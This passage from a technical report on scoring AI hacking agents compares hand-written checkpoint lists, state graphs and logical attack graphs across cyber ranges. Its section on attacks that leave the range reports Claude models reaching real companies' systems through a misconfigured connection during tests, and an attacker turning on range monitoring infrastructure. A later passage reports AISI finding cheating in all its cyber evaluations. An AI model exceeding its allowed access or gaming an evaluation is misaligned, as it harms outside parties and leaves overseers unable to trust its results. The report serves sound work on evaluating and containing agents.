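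The scenario that took 28 hosts used no catalogued vulnerabilities, so a graph based on a vulnerability search could miss the entire route. The builder can add rules for the techniques and facts about the accounts. The builder can look up which service accounts have weak passwords and which accounts can copy password data, while an outsider would have to discover this.

AEGIS also leaves out mass propagation. In the human-written scenarios, attackers who had gained control of the domain used its central settings or stolen passwords to take over many hosts at once, whereas AEGIS plans for one host at a time. A graph with the same limitation would overestimate how many steps an attacker needs to take over the whole network.

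AEGIS's graph also omits passwords. The program tries stolen passwords on other hosts, but its states record only shells. Tung and colleagues suggest adding credentials, permissions and trust relationships to make the search more efficient. A graph used as ground truth needs them anyway, because without them a scorer can't tell whether an agent had the password for a login it attempted.

Before the exercise, AEGIS also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that nobody had intended. A graph generated from the range's specification would have left out any routes through them. Builders who discover such an opening can close it or add it to the graph. Closing it is simpler before the first test, but once agents have attacked the range, adding it keeps later runs comparable with earlier ones.

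The builders can also check the graph by running agents on the range, but this covers only the parts of the graph that the agents reach. Tung and colleagues ran two agents, Cochise and OpenHands, three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Both found hosts, services and possible vulnerabilities, but neither moved from one host to another. Cochise never broke in, and it concentrated on the web server instead of looking for weaknesses on other hosts. OpenHands broke in on every run but scanned only one internal subnet. It lost its session eight times in total, and each time it repeated the same exploit instead of setting up a more stable connection.

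These results show that an agent's logs may contain no evidence about most of the graph, although they don't show what current models, which are far more capable, can do. To test the graph's deeper parts, the builder can start agents on different hosts, with the access they would have gained by getting there themselves.

### When an agent succeeds at a step that the graph lacks

To find out whether the graph lacks a fact or a rule, or whether something changed during the run, the tester can do the following:

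1. Save the agent's log and a snapshot of the network before resetting anything.
2. Restore the network and repeat the step from the same position. If it fails, replay the whole run, because an earlier step may have changed something.
3. Once the step works again, remove possible preconditions one at a time, for example by closing a port or withdrawing an account's rights, to find out which ones it needs.
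4. Add the missing fact. If the facts were already there but no rule connected them, add a rule.
5. Regenerate the graph and test the other new steps that appear. A new rule may apply to many hosts.
6. Rescore all earlier runs against the new graph.

The second step is easier if agents have to submit evidence. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues requires a working demonstration of each vulnerability an agent reports, and a program checks that the demonstration has a real effect on the target.

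If the step never works again, something other than the agent may have made it possible. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, for example, simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. An attacker could then reach a host that should have been offline. If users do this regularly, the graph needs a rule for users restarting machines.

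Rescoring can change how agents rank. In the earlier example, the builders overlooked the weakness in the file server, and two agents each scored 50%, although only one reached the database. After the builders add F to the graph, the agent that reached the database has two of three privileges (67%) and the other has one (33%). Every published score should therefore include the version of the graph used to calculate it.

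The overlap between agents' discoveries gives a rough estimate of how many steps the graph still lacks. Suppose one agent finds 12 missing steps and another finds 10, with six in common. The second agent found half of the first agent's steps, so if the two searched independently, its 10 steps are probably about half of all the missing ones. The total would then be about 20, of which the agents have found 16. The true total is probably higher, because agents tend to find the same easy steps.

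Builders should also check whether the range has changed since the last test. *A Cyber Range Evaluation* describes a calibration round at the start of each day, in which the attack program ran without a defender. If a route that worked the day before fails in such a round, the tester can look for a fault before scoring any agents.

### Attacks that leave the range

A graph of the range can't show everything an agent can do if the agent can reach systems outside the range. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of real companies, during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions stated which systems were part of the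 exercise.

Such a leak can also corrupt the graph. If an agent obtains a tool or password from outside and uses it on the range, it may complete a step that the graph correctly lists as impossible. A tester who didn't notice the leak might add a rule that holds only while the range is connected to the internet. Testers should check whether any traffic left the range before they investigate an unexpected success.

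An agent can also get out through the range's own infrastructure, such as its monitoring system and the platform that hosts its machines. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacker blocked by the defender extended its efforts to this infrastructure. Tung and colleagues told their agents that the monitoring system was out of bounds, but an instruction alone doesn't prevent an agent from connecting to it. Any infrastructure that an agent can reach belongs in the graph, even if attacking it earns no credit.

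Searching the logs afterwards can miss an escape. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, because it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It is safer to block outgoing traffic at the edge of the range, try to connect to the outside from every host before each test, and stop the test if anything gets through.

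## Which construction fits the test networks now in use?

Generating a logical graph takes little compute for any range covered here, since the largest have about 50 hosts. A state graph is also feasible for most of them, because their builders usually plan one narrow attack route. It becomes infeasible when an attacker can compromise dozens of hosts in any order.

### Current ranges for AI agents

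AISI has published results for two ranges, each with a planned sequence of steps. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) describes the range's nine milestones, which run from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

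Three research groups have built larger collections. Liu and colleagues made eight multi-host ranges for AgentCyberRange. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 MHBench networks, ten designed by hand and 30 generated by a program. *RangeFactory* produced RangeBench, which places each attack chain in four networks of different sizes.

| Range | Hosts | Subnets | Planned attack | What earns credit |
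|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 | 4 | 32 steps | Each step completed |
| Cooling Tower | – | – | 7 steps | Each step completed |
| AgentCyberRange (8 ranges) | 15–23 each, 156 in total | 3–7 | 3–6 hosts to take | A marker file on each host taken |
| MHBench (40 networks) | 22–50 | 1–4 | 5–104 tasks | Each critical host or data file obtained |
| RangeBench (1,148 ranges) | About 7–50 | 3 tiers | 3 hosts to take | Each hidden objective reached in order |

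Tung and colleagues tested AEGIS on a network of similar size, with 46 hosts. AISI was also testing models on a new range in July 2026, but its *Incident Report* (2026) doesn't give the range's size.

Step counts from different ranges are not comparable, because they depend on how finely the builders divide the work. Singer and colleagues give 104 as the largest number of tasks on any MHBench network, yet their appendix lists 246 for a network modelled on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax.

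Agents can already finish both of AISI's planned attacks. In May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. Once two agents both regularly complete all 32 steps, a scorer can no longer distinguish them by the number of steps and has to compare their routes.

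### What a hand-written list measures

For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps completed over ten runs against the amount of text the model has processed, which shows where agents get stuck. In July 2026, for example, GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark of ten hacking challenges, each on its own virtual machine. Each challenge is divided into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or opening a first shell, based on solutions that people had published. An agent earns a checkpoint by achieving the result with any tool. One language model summarises the agent's log, and another compares the summary with the checkpoints.

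Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested whether the checkpoints were clear by having two people independently mark each of 60 logs. The raters agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best pair of language models reached 0.72 against the human raters. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

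The main strength of a checkpoint list is that it rewards partial progress. In DeepRed's preliminary tests, no agent gained full control of any of the ten machines, so scoring only the final goal would have given every agent zero. In the main test, the ten models' average scores ranged from 5% to 35% of the checkpoints. A list can also give credit for steps that attack graphs normally leave out because they yield no new privilege, such as identifying a service.

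The main weakness is that an agent can lose credit for taking a route missing from the list, like the one through the overlooked file server in the earlier example. How much it loses depends on the scoring rule. If the list contains only the web server and then the database server, that agent scores 50% when each result counts separately, 100% when the score is the furthest result reached, and 0% when results count only in order.

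Al-Kaswan and colleagues state that each of their challenges has a single solution path, and they recommend a separate list for each path when a challenge has several. This soon becomes impractical, since the line of 20 hosts with two exploits per host would need more than a million lists.

Scoring by hosts taken avoids much of this problem. On AgentCyberRange, the agent proves that it controls a host by writing a file there, in a root-only directory if the task includes gaining root. It gets the same credit whichever route it took. But the files don't show whether a failed step was possible or whether the agent took a detour. The tester still has to decide which hosts count. The eight ranges have 43 hosts on their planned routes, but the published single-attempt success rates are all multiples of 1/41, so two of those hosts apparently don't count.

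Singer and colleagues came closer to scoring agents against a graph. To analyse failures, they drew state graphs for ten networks by hand and listed the commands that a successful attack needs. They classed a task as irrelevant if its command and host appeared nowhere in this reference solution. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the tasks that the best existing agent attempted were irrelevant. They had to check by hand that none of these tasks belonged to a working route they had overlooked, which took so much effort that they limited this detailed analysis to two networks.

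Agents leave the planned route. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. After the incident later that month, in which agents targeted real people and organisations, AISI began adding checks that each task can be solved by the planned route. These checks guard against impossible tasks, but they don't show whether other routes exist.

### How many states the ranges have

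The growth formulas give *k* + 1 states for a strict chain of *k* steps and 2ᵏ for *k* independent privileges. The storage figures below assume about 2.3 kilobytes per state, as in Li and Hale's graph of 150 computers.

| What the attacker can gain | States | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 32 privileges in a strict chain | 33 | 76 kilobytes |
| 20 independent privileges | 1,048,576 | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 30 independent privileges | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2.5 terabytes |
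| 46 independent privileges | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 160 petabytes |

AISI describes its ranges as sequential attack chains. If each step becomes possible only after the one before, the planned attack has 33 states on The Last Ones and eight on Cooling Tower. Unplanned weaknesses could add many more states. If an attacker could compromise 20 hosts on The Last Ones in any order, there would be about a million states (2²⁰), or about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) if ordinary and root access count separately.

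RangeBench shows most clearly that the number of hosts is a poor guide to the number of states. Its planned attacks have four states each, whether the network has 7 hosts or 50, because hosts that nobody can exploit add no states. The additional hosts still make the attack harder for an agent. Kimi-K3, the strongest of four models tested, completed 60.8% of the attacks on the smallest networks and 50.2% on the largest, where it used 70% more tool calls.

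Each AgentCyberRange network has at most six hosts on its planned route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. Even if an attacker could take six hosts in any order, there would be only 3⁶ = 729 states, counting no access, ordinary access and root access separately for each host. If all 23 hosts on the largest range turned out to be exploitable, the number could rise to 3²³, or about 94 billion.

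The networks in MHBench vary far more. The next table covers five of the hand-designed ones, on the assumption that a state records only which hosts the attacker controls and, where it matters, whether the attacker has root on them.

| Network | What the attacker can do | States | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 25 hosts | Find the password to the next host on each host | 26 | 60 kilobytes |
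| Dumbbell A, 30 hosts | Take any of 15 web servers, each with the password to its own database | 3¹⁵ = 14 million | 33 gigabytes |
| Star, 25 hosts | Exploit any host directly | 2²⁵ = 34 million | 77 gigabytes |
| Dumbbell B, 30 hosts | As in Dumbbell A, but with root needed for the passwords and data | 5¹⁵ = 31 billion | 70 terabytes |
| Equifax, 50 hosts | Take either of two web servers, one with the passwords to 48 databases | 2 × (1 + 2⁴⁸) = 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 million terabytes |

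The Equifax network has 2 × (1 + 2⁴⁸) states. The factor of 2 is for the web server without passwords, which the attacker may or may not hold. The other web server is either untouched or held along with any combination of the 48 databases. A state graph is therefore infeasible for this network, and impractical for Dumbbell B, unless the program groups identical hosts. If the program only counts how many databases the attacker holds, the Equifax network has 2 × (1 + 49) = 100 states, but the graph no longer shows which databases those are.

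The number of states also depends on what each state records. Every host on the chain network holds data to steal. An attacker who controls *j* hosts may have copied the data from any subset of them, so recording the copies raises the total from 26 states to 2²⁶ − 1, or about 67 million. Copying a file doesn't make any further step possible, so a scorer can leave copying out of the states and count the stolen files separately.

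The 30 generated networks are probably easier, because the generator adds weaknesses along routes to chosen goals. One of them has 41 hosts and seven goals. If the seven routes were separate and took three steps each, it would have 4⁷ = 16,384 states.

The logical graph is small in every case. Fifty hosts form 2,450 ordered pairs, so even with ten vulnerable services on each host, MulVAL would need at most 24,500 derivations for reaching services from other hosts and 500 for exploiting them, plus a few hundred for the attacker's own machine. MulVAL handled much larger networks in 2006. The Equifax network needs 51 derivations if reaching and exploiting a service count as one step: two for the web servers, one for finding the passwords and 48 for the databases.

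But in some of these ranges an attacker can lose privileges, which a logical graph does not represent. AgentCyberRange restarts some hosts periodically, so an agent must keep a way to regain access. Some of its ranges also have software that blocks or removes attack tools, or a simulated defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans.

### Combining the two constructions

A tester can keep most of the logical graph's savings by enumerating states only where one step removes something that another needs. The procedure below is a design based on the methods described earlier, not a published tool with measured results. It assumes that each exploit's description lists what the exploit removes, and that no exploit requires a fact to be absent.

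1. Build the logical graph and ignore removals for now.
2. Work backwards from the goals and keep only the facts and exploits that can contribute to them. If every privilege earns credit, treat each one as a goal.
3. Compare what each exploit removes with what the others need. Mark an exploit as destructive if it removes something that a step towards a different privilege needs and that doesn't come back by itself.
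4. From the starting state, apply all the exploits that are not destructive until they yield nothing new. Save the resulting set of facts as a node.
5. From each node, try every available destructive exploit separately, and repeat step 4 after each one. If the result matches an existing node, draw an edge to that node.
6. When there are no new nodes, discard any exploit that was not possible in any node.

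Applying the harmless exploits first is safe because they can't block a later step. If the facts and descriptions are correct, then for every position an attacker can reach on the real network, some node contains everything the attacker holds there. An exploit that is impossible in every node is therefore impossible on every route. An exploit whose only limit is that it can't work twice needs no mark, unless another step can take away the privilege it gave.

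Suppose that, in the example network with twenty front servers, the exploit against the web server permanently crashes the web service. The exploit from the web server to the database server has to send its request through that service, so the route through the web server doesn't work. The ordinary logical graph, with its 40 derivations, still includes it among the 20 two-step routes to the database.

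Every front server can lead to the database, so step 2 removes nothing. Step 3 marks only the exploit against the web server as destructive. Without that exploit, the attacker can take the other 19 front servers and the database server, which gives a node with 20 privileges. Using it from there leads to a node with all 21 privileges, but with the web service down.

The exploit from the web server to the database is impossible in both nodes, because the attacker doesn't hold the web server before the crash and the service is down afterwards. The procedure therefore discards it and leaves 39 derivations and 19 two-step routes, all of which work. The procedure needs two nodes, whereas a full state graph has 2,097,150.

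With two front servers, the result is easy to check by hand. WD is no longer reachable, which leaves six states: the start, W, F, WF, FD and WFD. The procedure produces nodes for FD and WFD and correctly reports that all three privileges are attainable. If the web server is the only front server, neither node contains D, so the procedure correctly reports that the goal is unattainable.

To check an agent's log, the scorer would update the list of facts after each step, removing any that no longer hold. An attempt to reach the database through the crashed service would then count as impossible. The scorer can run the procedure from the agent's last position to find out whether the agent could still have reached the goal. It should also keep the exploits that step 2 drops, because an agent might use one and break something. Finding the shortest route still needs a separate search.

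The graph this procedure builds can also grow exponentially, because *r* destructive exploits can produce 2ʳ nodes, or more if their order affects the result. When conflicts are in unconnected parts of the network, the program can enumerate each part separately, so two groups of ten destructive exploits need about 2,000 nodes instead of a million. An active defender, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, is much harder to include because they can remove almost anything at any time.

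Like this design, *RangeFactory* uses a quick logical check to reduce the work left for a slower one, but its slower check is to run the attack. The logical check rejected 21,949 of 23,789 proposed combinations of exploits. In a comparison with 200 proposals per method, 13.5% of the chains worked when the system matched exploits only by descriptions of the vulnerabilities and services. The share rose to 43.5% when the system matched the capabilities that each exploit requires and provides, and to 60% when it also checked other requirements observed in earlier attacks. The agent caused some of the failures, but the differences suggest that accurate descriptions of exploits matter at least as much as the choice of graph.

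### Comparing the options

| Option | Complete? | Sound? | Computing cost | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written list | Only if it includes every working route | Yes, if the builders have run each route on the current network | Very low | Write and test every route, and add any that agents discover |
| State graph | If the facts and exploit descriptions cover everything | If they are also correct, including what each exploit removes | Exponential in the number of independent privileges | Supply the facts, and record what each exploit needs, gives and removes |
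| Logical graph | On the same condition as a state graph | Only if, in addition, no step removes something another needs | Polynomial | Supply the facts, and record what each exploit needs and gives |
| Combined procedure | On the same condition as a state graph | On the same condition as a state graph | Low with few destructive exploits, exponential with many | The same as for a state graph |

A list of checkpoints still takes work after it is written, because each log has to be marked against it. DeepRed's raters at first needed several hours to mark a log, and later just under an hour. Language models reduced this to a few minutes, but someone with security expertise still had to write the checkpoints and review the models' marking. With a graph, most of the work comes before the first run, in testing the exploits and recording their effects.

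For The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and RangeBench, a logical graph of all the hosts would be more useful than a state graph of only the planned attack, which would be a single line and add nothing to the existing list. The logical graph could show routes that the builders didn't plan. It would also suit MHBench, including the Equifax network, and the tester could fall back on the combined procedure if tests reveal exploits that interfere with each other. On AgentCyberRange, the combined procedure could account for crashes and other lasting effects of the agent's exploits. Where a simulated defender reacts to the agent, the tester would also have to update the graph during each run.
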